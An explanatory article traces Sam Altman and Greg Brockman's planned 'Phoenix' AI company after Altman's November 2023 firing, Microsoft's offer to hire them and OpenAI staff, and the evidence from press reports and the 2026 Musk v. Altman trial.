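# Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's plan for a new AI company after the November 2023 OpenAI firing

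## The firing and who held power at OpenAI

The board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president and a fellow co-founder, resigned the same day. Over the next few days the two men planned a new AI company, and reporters wrote that they were pitching it to investors. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered jobs to both of them and to any colleague who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Altman got his job back five days after the firing.

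How much the planned company had to do with Altman's return is harder to establish than the order of events. That depends partly on what each party could do to the others that weekend, which in turn depended on the unusual way OpenAI's founders had structured the organization.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a single system that could match or exceed people at all economically valuable mental work, would benefit everyone. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would need very large sums, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. They capped each investor's return at a fixed multiple of the original stake.

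The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a for-profit company, which controlled the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft held a minority stake in OpenAI Global, while employees and other investors held theirs through a separate holding company. Outsiders and staff therefore held most of the financial interest in the business, but they did not elect the people who ran it. The nonprofit's directors ("the board") had that power and could dismiss the chief executive whenever they saw fit.

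Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, described how little power investors had over the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and other well-known venture funds had no say either. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors they think have blundered, and the directors owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look after their interests. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, and the company said in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

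Part of this is normal for charities. As The Fletcher School explains in a commentary on OpenAI's governance, people who invest in a business that a nonprofit owns may share in the profits, but they typically can't sit on the board or choose its members, because that would look like a conflict of interest. What was out of the ordinary was the scale. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino how unusual it was for a venture that needed so much capital to give the providers of that capital no voice. (OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit now holds 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. None of that was in place in 2023.)

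At the beginning of November 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, Brockman as president and chairman of the board and Sutskever as chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so Sutskever and the three outside directors could remove Altman and Brockman only if all four agreed. Three other directors had left during 2023 and had not been replaced. On a board of nine, the same four would have been one vote short.

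### 17 November 2023

By the time of the decision, Sutskever, one of the four, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, he testified in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also expressed doubts to directors. She, Toner and Sutskever began to document what Altman did, according to a later summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The summary dates the vote to 16 November, the day before anyone outside the board's circle heard of it.

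At about noon in California on the 17th, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman was the chairman, who would normally decide when the board meets, but he was not on the call and had not known it would happen. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that, by Brockman's account that day, Sutskever told him on a separate call that he was off the board.

OpenAI (2023) announced that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's ability to do its job. The directors gave no example of anything he had said or withheld. They named Murati interim chief executive and promised a search for a permanent one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report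 that Confino cites.

Accounts of what happened to Brockman are often wrong, partly because the board's announcement could make his removal sound voluntary. The directors wrote that he "will be stepping down as chairman" and would keep his role at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Under oath in 2026, Brockman described an eight-minute call in which he learned that he had lost his board seat and Altman had lost his job. Nobody on the call told him why. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported this testimony and wrote that he called the board's actions "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed."

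Brockman quit within hours, writing "Based on today's news, I quit" in a message that *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) quoted that evening. The board had fired only Altman, though some later reports state that it fired both men. It removed Brockman as a director and chairman but wanted him to keep working at OpenAI, and he chose to leave. The directors therefore had not planned to lose him and could not have expected to face the two founders together outside the company.

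Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned the same day, as did the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Brockman testified that he expected to start a new AI company with Altman, and that he and the colleagues who had quit with him began planning it.

### The share sale that hung over the staff

The firing also threatened a large payout for the employees who stayed. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which buyers agree to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. In the autumn of 2023, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

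OpenAI's valuation had been $29 billion in April, when it raised $300 million from venture investors, as Kylie Robison noted in Fortune on the day of the firing. Citing a September Wall Street Journal report, she put the expected valuation in the tender offer at $80 billion to $90 billion. If the share price rose in step with the valuation, a holding worth $100,000 in April would have sold for close to $300,000 in the offer. The money would have gone to the employees who sold shares, whereas an ordinary funding round puts money into the company.

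The sale of employee shares had not closed by 17 November. The buyers had agreed on a price with Altman in charge and the researchers in place, and they might now pay less or withdraw. Staff would then keep their shares but have no buyer at a valuation near $86 billion. Employees had opinions of Altman and the board that the money doesn't explain, but anyone who planned to sell had a financial reason to want the company restored quickly.

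### Who could do what next

The board had the strongest legal position. Nobody could overrule it, and it could appoint a new chief executive and wait out the protests. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who were free to resign and in money and computing power from outside. Investors could refuse further funds, as far as their contracts allowed, or put the money into a rival company under Altman.

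Microsoft had more options than any other backer. It could withhold the computers that ran OpenAI's technology, which Confino considered greater leverage than anything the venture funds had, and it could hire whoever left. It also had reason to act, because by Robison's account its shares fell 1.7% on the Friday, reducing its market value by nearly $47 billion. But Nadella at first publicly supported the new management, writing that afternoon that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

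The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote on the Monday after the firing that the directors could keep controlling OpenAI's legal entities forever, but there would be little point if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft. Maria Aspan quoted him in Fortune the next day and concluded that Microsoft's money had essentially given it implicit control of OpenAI. That seems too strong for 17 November, when Microsoft got a minute's notice of a decision it could not stop. Afterwards, though, Microsoft could make the board's control of OpenAI worth much less by hiring its staff.

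### Where the evidence comes from

A few people made public statements under their own names in those days, and there is little doubt about what they said. Almost everything else, including what Altman told investors and what the directors feared, rests on two kinds of evidence with different faults.

One source is the reporting from November 2023. Journalists published within hours of the firing, relying mostly on unnamed sources. Those people spoke while events were fresh, and some of them were probably present. But readers can't tell who they were, or whether three articles relied on three different people or the same one. The sources also may not have been neutral. Someone close to Altman who told a reporter that investors were lining up behind a new company would also have been sending the board that message, intentionally or not.

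The other kind is the record of Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit tried in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Named witnesses testified under oath and faced hostile questions, and the lawyers produced messages from the time. In one exchange, which Fortune (2026) described as the source of countless memes, Altman asked Murati during his days out of office whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., and the court streamed live audio from 4 May (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026).

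Before the trial began, Musk's lawyers wanted to use parts of a deposition in which McCauley answered questions about a 2025 Wall Street Journal article on Altman's removal. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the article was hearsay, a statement from outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. No witness at the trial had written it, so nobody could be cross-examined on it, and reading it aloud to McCauley did not change that. Toner could testify about an article in The Economist, however, because she and McCauley had written it.

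The same order excluded the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing after Altman's return. WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Witnesses could tell the jury only that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. So the trial record, though more reliable than the press reports, covers less.

Sworn testimony also has weaknesses. The witnesses were recalling a frantic weekend from two and a half years earlier. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Musk wanted both of them out of their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported Gonzalez Rogers's remark that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". A text message from 19 November 2023 is usually better evidence of what its writer wanted that day than the writer's memory in May 2026.

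Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity he had paid for into a business that enriched its insiders, and it accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove the two men, undo the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. The lawsuit was not about the firing, but the events of November 2023 came up, largely because the two sides were fighting over whether Altman could be trusted.

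The three-week trial ended on 18 May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year statute of limitations had run out. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed every claim, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), although Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, announced that they had found OpenAI and its founders not liable for breach of trust. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whose account of November 2023 was true. Musk said he would appeal.

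## What Altman and Brockman planned and what investors were told

The Information, a subscription technology news site, seems to have been the first to report on the new company. On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, its reporters Kate Clark and Cory Weinberg wrote that Altman "has been telling investors" about plans for an AI venture. Their only source, a person "familiar with the matter", also said that Brockman would probably join and that the project was still in development. The reporters could not find out what kind of company it would be.

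According to *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), The New York Times reported on Saturday, citing three anonymous sources, that Altman and Brockman were pitching an AI startup to investors and had spent Friday night sketching out a vision for it and discussing which former colleagues to include. A later Times story, carried by The San Juan Daily Star, also cited three people, probably the same ones, for the claim that the two men were "racing to set up a new AI company" by Friday evening.

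Deccan Herald printed an early version of Reuters' story that only relayed the claims in The Information. Three Reuters reporters, Tong, Hu and Dastin (2023), then found a source of their own, and The Korea Times ran their full story as *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman discusses possible return, mulls new AI venture* (2023). The source said Altman was discussing a possible return with OpenAI's executives, including how to improve its governance, while also working out with some core researchers and other loyal colleagues how they could start a company, and that either might happen. A second source said some employees were thinking of quitting if Altman was not back by the end of the weekend, and a third said others supported joining him in a new company. It wasn't clear whether even Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had already resigned, would go with him.

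At least three people told reporters about the plan within about a day of the firing, and perhaps five or six if none of them spoke to more than one outlet. All of them said Altman was planning a company with people from OpenAI. The evidence about investors is thinner. The Information's one source and the Times's three said Altman was already talking to investors. Reuters's sources said OpenAI's existing backers, including Microsoft, were considering whether to push the board to restore him, because they feared a mass exodus of staff. By 3:47 p.m. in California on Saturday, The Information was also reporting that investors were trying to get him reinstated.

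Two investors publicly took Altman's side. Late on Friday Ron Conway, the founder of the investment firm SV Angel, called the firing a "Board coup" and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. In the post, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he objected to how the board had treated the two founders but did not offer to fund them. On Saturday Vinod Khosla, whose firm Khosla Ventures had backed OpenAI early on, posted that the firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does ...". He did not name a sum. In a Bloomberg story that ran as Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*, unnamed people said that several prominent venture firms, some of them already investors in OpenAI, were ready to back any new venture of Altman's.

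### The chip venture and the Ive device

Most of that Bloomberg story was about money Altman had been seeking for two other businesses before the firing. One was a chip company code-named Tigris. In the weeks before 17 November, he had travelled to the Middle East to raise billions of dollars for it. He wanted it to make processors for heavy AI workloads that would compete with Nvidia's on price and lower OpenAI's cost of running ChatGPT. The company did not exist yet, and the talks with investors were at an early stage.

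The other was an AI hardware device that he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. According to Fortune, Altman had discussed the two ventures with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and was looking for tens of billions of dollars. The fundraising overlapped with the tender offer for employee shares. SoftBank and others had hoped to take part but ended up on a waiting list for a later sale, and in the meantime Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures.

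Clark and Weinberg reported that on the Friday morning before he was fired, Altman was still talking to semiconductor executives, including some at the chip designer Arm, about early efforts to design cheaper chips for companies such as OpenAI. The reporters couldn't learn whether he was representing OpenAI or a separate venture. The work would probably have taken years.

Press reports soon mixed up these projects with the post-firing plan. The Decoder's *Ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman plans new AI venture* suggested that the new company could include hardware devices and chip development. Fox Business' *Sam Altman reportedly planning new AI venture after OpenAI ouster* mentioned the two earlier pitches and said it was unclear whether Altman would pursue either. A second Fox Business story, *Sam Altman sought funding for new AI ventures before OpenAI ouster*, raised the fear that talented staff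 would follow Altman if he pursued "either venture under consideration", meaning the chips or the device. But the employees whom Reuters described were thinking of joining a rival AI lab, whereas the chip company would have been a supplier to OpenAI.

The confusion makes the new-company plan look much closer to being funded than the evidence supports, because SoftBank, the two Gulf funds and the tens of billions all relate to the chip and device projects.

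The Guardian reported that Altman was telling investors about a new company before the board fired him. It probably confused his earlier fundraising for the chip venture and the device with the new plan, though that is an inference. There is little evidence that he was pitching a rival AI lab before the firing. Clark and Weinberg's report doesn't rule this out, since their phrase "has been telling investors" leaves the starting date open. But the Times's sources said the two men were still sketching the idea on Friday night, and both founders have since dated it to after the firing. Secretly raising money for a competitor would also have given the directors an obvious reason to dismiss Altman, and they never gave a reason like it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of his cross-examination in 2026 on whether Altman was honest. The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered it at length, including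 Molo's questions about Altman's outside business interests, and reported no accusation of this kind.

### What the two men said later

Altman has said openly that his first thought after the firing was to do something else. Fortune (2024) reported that, at Davos in January 2024, he recalled being "super confused, super caught off-guard" and immediately thinking about what he would do next. He did not seriously consider returning until some directors called him the following morning.

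Altman gave a fuller account two months later, in the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said his job at OpenAI had become running a fairly large company, but he had always liked working with the researchers most. So on the Friday afternoon he thought he could "just go do a very focused AGI research effort" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). By that night he was excited and talking to people about it. Nobody has said much more publicly about the new company's purpose. It would have been a research lab, presumably smaller and less commercial than OpenAI. He didn't explain who would own it or whether a nonprofit would control it.

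In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek that his initial reaction had been to start another AI company. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*, reported from that interview that he had planned to pitch ideas to investors with Brockman, whereas the 2023 articles described him as already pitching. In the Fridman interview he spoke only of "talking to people", who could have been investors, researchers or friends. The claim that investors heard a pitch therefore still depends on the anonymous sources of 18 November. It is believable, since Altman knew most of the investors who mattered and could have reached several by phone in an evening. He may have done little more than tell a friend that he was starting something and would be in touch.

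The planned company's name, "Phoenix", comes from Brockman, who appeared on The Knowledge Project, an interview podcast made by the website Farnam Street, in April 2026, the month the trial began. The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), dated 22 April, is billed as his most detailed first-person account yet of the 72 hours after the firing. The episode's page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, summarises his story of how the backup company was designed at Altman's house "the next morning", which was Saturday. This fits reasonably well with the Times's report of a vision sketched on Friday night, if the two men talked that evening and worked on the details the next day. The name may suggest OpenAI rising again somewhere else, but one word is weak evidence of that.

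"Backup" is harder to reconcile with Altman's account, because a backup is a second choice and Altman has described the new lab as what he wanted to do at that point. The podcast's producers, rather than Brockman, may have chosen the word. The timing could also explain it. The directors called Altman that same Saturday morning, so if "Phoenix" took shape around then, it would have become a fallback almost as soon as it had a name.

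A few weeks after the podcast, Brockman confirmed under oath that he and the colleagues who quit with him had begun planning a company (The Verge, *The blip*, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported this account, telling the court that what had "started off as, essentially, a bunch of people leaving" turned into people "talking about creating a new company", which he found very concerning (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Nadella was not entirely neutral, since Musk was suing Microsoft too, but neither he nor Brockman had an obvious reason to invent the plan.

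Altman's testimony added less. The Mendocino Voice reported that he told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to go back, but its report did not mention what he would have done instead. California Insider reported that he returned partly because he thought it would be the last chance to create an AI lab with OpenAI's mission and structure. If he believed that in November 2023, he expected "Phoenix" to lack one or the other. But he was answering a charge that he had betrayed a charity's mission, so he had good reason to stress his attachment to it.

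Later in 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman talked about interpersonal tensions that OpenAI had not dealt with early enough when asked what had happened in November 2023. He did not mention a new company in that part of the interview.

No one names an investor who had committed money to the plan in the 2023 reporting, later interviews or trial coverage cited here. No one gives a sum, describes a term sheet (an investor's short outline of proposed deal terms) or identifies a legal entity either. Khosla came closest, with a public promise that left the amount and terms open. A trial exhibit could still supply these details, but the plan may have been too new for any of them to exist. Startup fundraising usually takes weeks, and Altman had only one night before directors asked him to discuss returning.

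### Why the plan gave way to a fight to return

By Altman's account, other people changed his mind. OpenAI's executives told him on Friday evening that they were going to fight the board's decision, but he went to bed still looking forward to the new lab. On Saturday morning two directors phoned. He told Fridman that they said they had not meant to destabilise the company and asked whether they could discuss his return. At first he didn't want to, but after thinking about OpenAI's staff, partners and shareholders he became willing to, on conditions.

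Rogelberg reported that two friends, Brian Chesky and Conway, also helped dissuade Altman from going ahead with a new company. Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had known Altman since 2009, when Altman mentored him at Y Combinator, a programme for new startups. Conway was an early investor in Airbnb and had publicly criticised the firing. Rogelberg quoted Chesky's advice to Altman, which The New York Times had published: "You should be willing to fight back at least a little more."

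In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that Chesky and Conway "stopped me from making several mistakes" and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them. He doesn't say what the mistakes were in the passages Rogelberg quotes, though her article can be read as implying that the new company was one of them. It is also unclear whether Chesky gave his advice before or after the directors' call. When Altman explained to Fridman how he came to reconsider, he mentioned the executives and the directors but not Chesky or Conway.

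Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker wrote that on the day of the firing Altman flew back to his house in San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quoted the passage in *OpenAI #16*, pointed out that this doesn't fit Altman's claim that he was ready to accept the firing until others fought back. A government in exile considers itself the rightful government and means to return, and the phrase was apparently Altman's own.

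Altman also has an interest in saying that he had moved on and came back only because the directors and his colleagues asked him to, since that looks better than spending the first evening organising against the board. Still, the evidence from that Friday mostly supports his account. He posted that day that he would "have more to say about what's next later", as quoted by Fox Business, and the Times's three sources said he was choosing colleagues for a new company that night. The New Yorker passage about a "war room" and Negronis at six each evening describes a routine that went on for days, so "war room" may suit the rest of the weekend better than its first few hours.

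The two accounts may also be closer than they look. According to Brockman, the group designed "Phoenix" at Altman's house, and The New Yorker placed the government in exile at his San Francisco home. The same people could have been planning both a new company and Altman's return to OpenAI in the same rooms, which is what Reuters's source described on the Saturday. Altman seems unlikely to have dropped one plan before taking up the other. He probably began with the new lab and gave more of his time to the return as its chances improved.

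Those chances collapsed on Sunday evening, when the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Altman, who had been expecting a deal every few hours, told Bloomberg that this was when he got angriest and decided he was "really done", according to Quartz. But he did not have to go back to the plan of building a company from nothing, because by then Microsoft was willing to hire the whole team.

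## Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues

Microsoft had started preparing to take Altman in well before his talks with the board collapsed. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit and published some of the text messages behind the offer. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella asked Altman if he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board, and Nadella told him to call when it was done because he had "one idea".

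He didn't say in the text what the idea was. At 8:25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then put money into the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith wrote that Microsoft was ready "if that's the direction we need to head". Altman answered "kk", which acknowledged the message without clearly accepting anything.

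Bloomberg reported that Saturday that Nadella had pledged to support Altman in whatever he did next. Smith's message, from the same day, bears that out, but Smith was describing a company that Microsoft itself would own. Bloomberg's readers could easily have concluded instead that Microsoft would invest in the new-company plan.

Late on Sunday, after the board had appointed Shear, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team". Robison (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, dated the news to 20 November because it was already Monday on the East Coast. Nadella did not mention a subsidiary or say how many colleagues he expected. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward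 to getting to know Shear.

On Tuesday 21 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised that if OpenAI did not reinstate Altman, Microsoft would hire every OpenAI employee who resigned and match their pay. The commentator M.G. Siegler quotes The Information's account of this promise in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Staff had presumably heard something similar earlier, since they had already threatened in the employee letter to leave for Microsoft.

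### Why Microsoft made the offer

Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had tried to make sure that Altman and Brockman "don't create a competing company" and came to Microsoft instead (Gulf News, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, 2026). He said he also did not want recruiters to pick off the employees (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026), and he wanted to keep the two men from working for Google or Musk's xAI (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

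This testimony is the strongest evidence linking the new-company plan to the Microsoft offer. Nadella made the offer himself and was testifying under oath. His account is also consistent with his pretrial deposition, in which he said the worst outcome would have been for all these people to leave and "go to our competition". Brockman's testimony supports the link too. He said Nadella had called him to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman said no, and from then on, in The Verge's paraphrase, "being a startup within Microsoft was an option too", alongside the company he and his colleagues were already planning.

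There is reason for some caution about this motive, because the evidence for it is what Nadella said later. Smith's message, as GeekWire quotes it, contains nothing about a rival company. The motive was also convenient to give in court, since Musk's side alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board, and wanting to keep valuable people away from competitors is ordinary business by comparison. Still, it would have been strange for Nadella not to worry about a rival, since The Information had reported the plan on the Saturday, hours before he forwarded Smith's message.

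Microsoft would probably have made the offer even without the plan. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core AI technology, according to GeekWire's report from the trial, and he stood to lose the people who built that technology wherever they went. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Siegler, citing messages and testimony that came out in January 2026, writes that the leaders of Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman. An independent company under Altman was one way Microsoft could lose them, and perhaps the most worrying, because he could have taken so many colleagues with him.

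Nadella did not particularly want to hire them either. In his deposition he called the move "definitely not my preferred thing" in "a world of bad choices". He would rather have kept OpenAI intact, perhaps partly because of competition law. Fortune (2023) pointed out that regulators had little to object to because Microsoft held only a minority stake in OpenAI's business, but that this might have changed if the board had not given way. Microsoft would have found it much harder to present hiring nearly all of the leading AI company's staff as a partnership.

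### What staff would have received, and the cost

A job at the same salary would not have been enough for most OpenAI employees. As Siegler explains, nobody at the time owned equity in OpenAI in the usual sense. The "shares" people held were rights to part of its future profits. Employees had hoped to sell these rights in the tender offer, but the rights might be worth nothing if everyone left.

Microsoft therefore planned to compensate them, though accounts differ on how. Gulf News, carrying a report by the news agency AFP, wrote that the subsidiary would acquire the stakes of employees who joined it, buying what they already owned. GeekWire described the money as enough to match their pay and their unvested equity, the stakes they had not yet earned and would give up by resigning. As The Information reported it, Scott's public promise covered compensation but specified neither arrangement.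 Employees who signed the letter would have known that Microsoft meant to be generous, but not what it would pay for a particular holding.

Reports of the trial put the cost of paying OpenAI employees for their equity at about $25 billion or up to $29 billion. Both figures come from a text message that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent to Altman and Nadella. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reported that the higher figure included the vested shares of Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman.

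Gulf News attributed the lower figure to one of OpenAI's co-founders, but Lightcap was not a co-founder. More importantly, the sources disagree on whether Microsoft had committed to paying the money. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, wrote that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion. The American Bazaar wrote that Nadella described nearly $25 billion as Microsoft's estimate of what the hiring could cost. "Estimate" fits Lightcap's message better, because he worked for OpenAI and was telling Microsoft what the hiring would cost, and the higher figure would apply only if Microsoft chose to pay Sutskever as well.

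The Information dates Lightcap's message to the day before Scott's promise, which makes it Monday 20 November. Nadella had announced the hiring the night before. He may have had a rough figure of his own by then, but Microsoft quite possibly made the offer before it learned the price.

The $25 billion was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Spread evenly over about 770 employees, it comes to more than $32 million each, although the real holdings must have been very uneven. At the tender offer's valuation of $86 billion, it would be about 29% of the company. That is much more plausible than Siegler's comparison with a valuation of $29 billion, which treats the employees' stakes as if they were the whole company. His comparison can't be right if Microsoft and other investors also had stakes.

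The estimate also left out Altman's pay, which Microsoft would have had to agree on separately because he had no stake of this kind. Nor did it include any payment to OpenAI's other investors, who would have been left with claims on the profits of a company that had lost its staff. Siegler suspects that Microsoft would have paid them something, if only to avoid being sued.

### How firm the offer was

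Nadella wrote on Sunday night that Altman and Brockman "will be joining Microsoft", but The Verge reported on 20 November that the move was not final. Nadella also said publicly that he was committed to Altman whatever the arrangement, which left room for Altman to return to OpenAI.

Microsoft's offer appears to have been firm. Its lawyers had prepared the new company, and its chief executive and chief technology officer had both publicly committed to the plan. If Nadella had backed out, he would have lost the people he was trying to keep. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nadella described the hiring in court as a contingency plan, to be used if necessary. His 2023 announcement did not include that condition, though Smith's message the night before did.

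It was uncertain whether Altman would actually join Microsoft. On 21 November, as he agreed to return to OpenAI, he wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening" and that this had clearly been the best path for him and the team. He was less enthusiastic when he testified in May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that he told the jury he had felt tempted to do pure research at Microsoft, where he could have "made a ton of money and had a much easier life", but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and its people.

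In 2023 Altman said he had decided to take the job, whereas in court he described feeling tempted by it. The 2023 statement was made closer to the events and agrees with what he told Bloomberg about his mood that Sunday evening. But he also had reason to be gracious to Microsoft in that statement, since he was turning down its offer and thanking Nadella for his support. In court, it suited him to sound as if he had kept OpenAI's mission in mind throughout. Most likely he did intend to join Microsoft on the Sunday night, and held to that decision only while a return to OpenAI looked impossible. By Tuesday morning he was texting Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish" about OpenAI.

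No contract signed by Altman or Brockman appears in the messages that GeekWire described or in the reports of Nadella's testimony. The closest thing in the published accounts is Siegler's statement that Nadella had offers drawn up for both men.

### Microsoft compared with a start-up

Microsoft had a great deal that "Phoenix" lacked, most obviously computing power, for someone who wanted to get back to training large models quickly. It had built custom supercomputers for OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from Nadella's testimony. A week before the announcement, it had also unveiled its own chip for training large language models, which Altman and OpenAI had helped to test, according to Courthouse News. A start-up would have had to rent capacity from Microsoft or one of its competitors when there was little to spare. Microsoft's own capacity was also limited. Nadella testified that it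 couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so a new team would presumably have wanted the same machines that OpenAI was using. That conflict might have mattered less if most of OpenAI's staff had moved.

Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's models and build commercial products from them. Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath quotes, described the 2023 agreement as covering everything OpenAI developed before or during its term, except artificial general intelligence. Former OpenAI researchers could perhaps have continued their work at Microsoft. In their own company, they would have had to build and train new models from scratch, because OpenAI owned the existing ones. Nobody tested the licence's limits, and OpenAI's board might well have sued if its former staff had used the licence to rebuild their work at Microsoft.

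Altman and Brockman could have registered a company on Monday morning as easily as Smith could, but they could not have funded it that day. No start-up could have raised $25 billion to compensate its new employees for their OpenAI stakes. It would have had to offer them its own shares and ask them to wait. Some researchers would have accepted that from Altman, but it is hard to imagine 700 people doing so within a week.

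The start-up's great advantage was that its founders could have chosen their investors and written their own rules, including whether a nonprofit would have a say. Microsoft would have owned Microsoft RAI, and Nadella testified that his company's responsibility was to its shareholders. It is unclear how much freedom the new team would have had. Brockman thought of it as a start-up within Microsoft, whereas Nadella announced a research team. Altman may not have minded the difference much at first. The pure research that tempted him at Microsoft sounds much like the focused lab that had excited him on the Friday night, but he would not have had to raise money for it.

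### What became of Microsoft RAI

Microsoft never used the subsidiary. Altman returned to OpenAI, most of the employees stayed, and the plan to hire them lapsed, as The American Bazaar reported. Gulf News wrote that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the firing, but Smith was still waiting to file the papers on the Saturday evening. It is unclear whether he filed them on the Monday.

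Siegler thinks that during the weekend of Altman's firing, Microsoft worked out how to hire a start-up's staff without buying the business. In March 2024 it hired much of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, in this way, and Google, Meta and others later made similar deals. The Inflection deal closely resembles the offer to Altman and his colleagues, but Siegler infers the connection from that resemblance and the few months between them.

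## Why the board took Altman back

The bargaining over Altman's return began with the directors' phone call on the morning of Saturday 18 November and ended with an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. The directors seemed ready to take him back on the first evening but refused on the second. By the third day, most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft.

In The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023), a source close to Altman said that on Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him and Brockman return, but had then wavered. They missed a 5 p.m. deadline by which many employees had been set to quit. Another source said Altman was "ambivalent" about going back and wanted significant changes to OpenAI's governance. The claim that the directors agreed in principle comes from one unnamed person on Altman's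 side, who had an interest in making them look indecisive. Altman seems to have believed something like it, though, because he later texted Murati to ask why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

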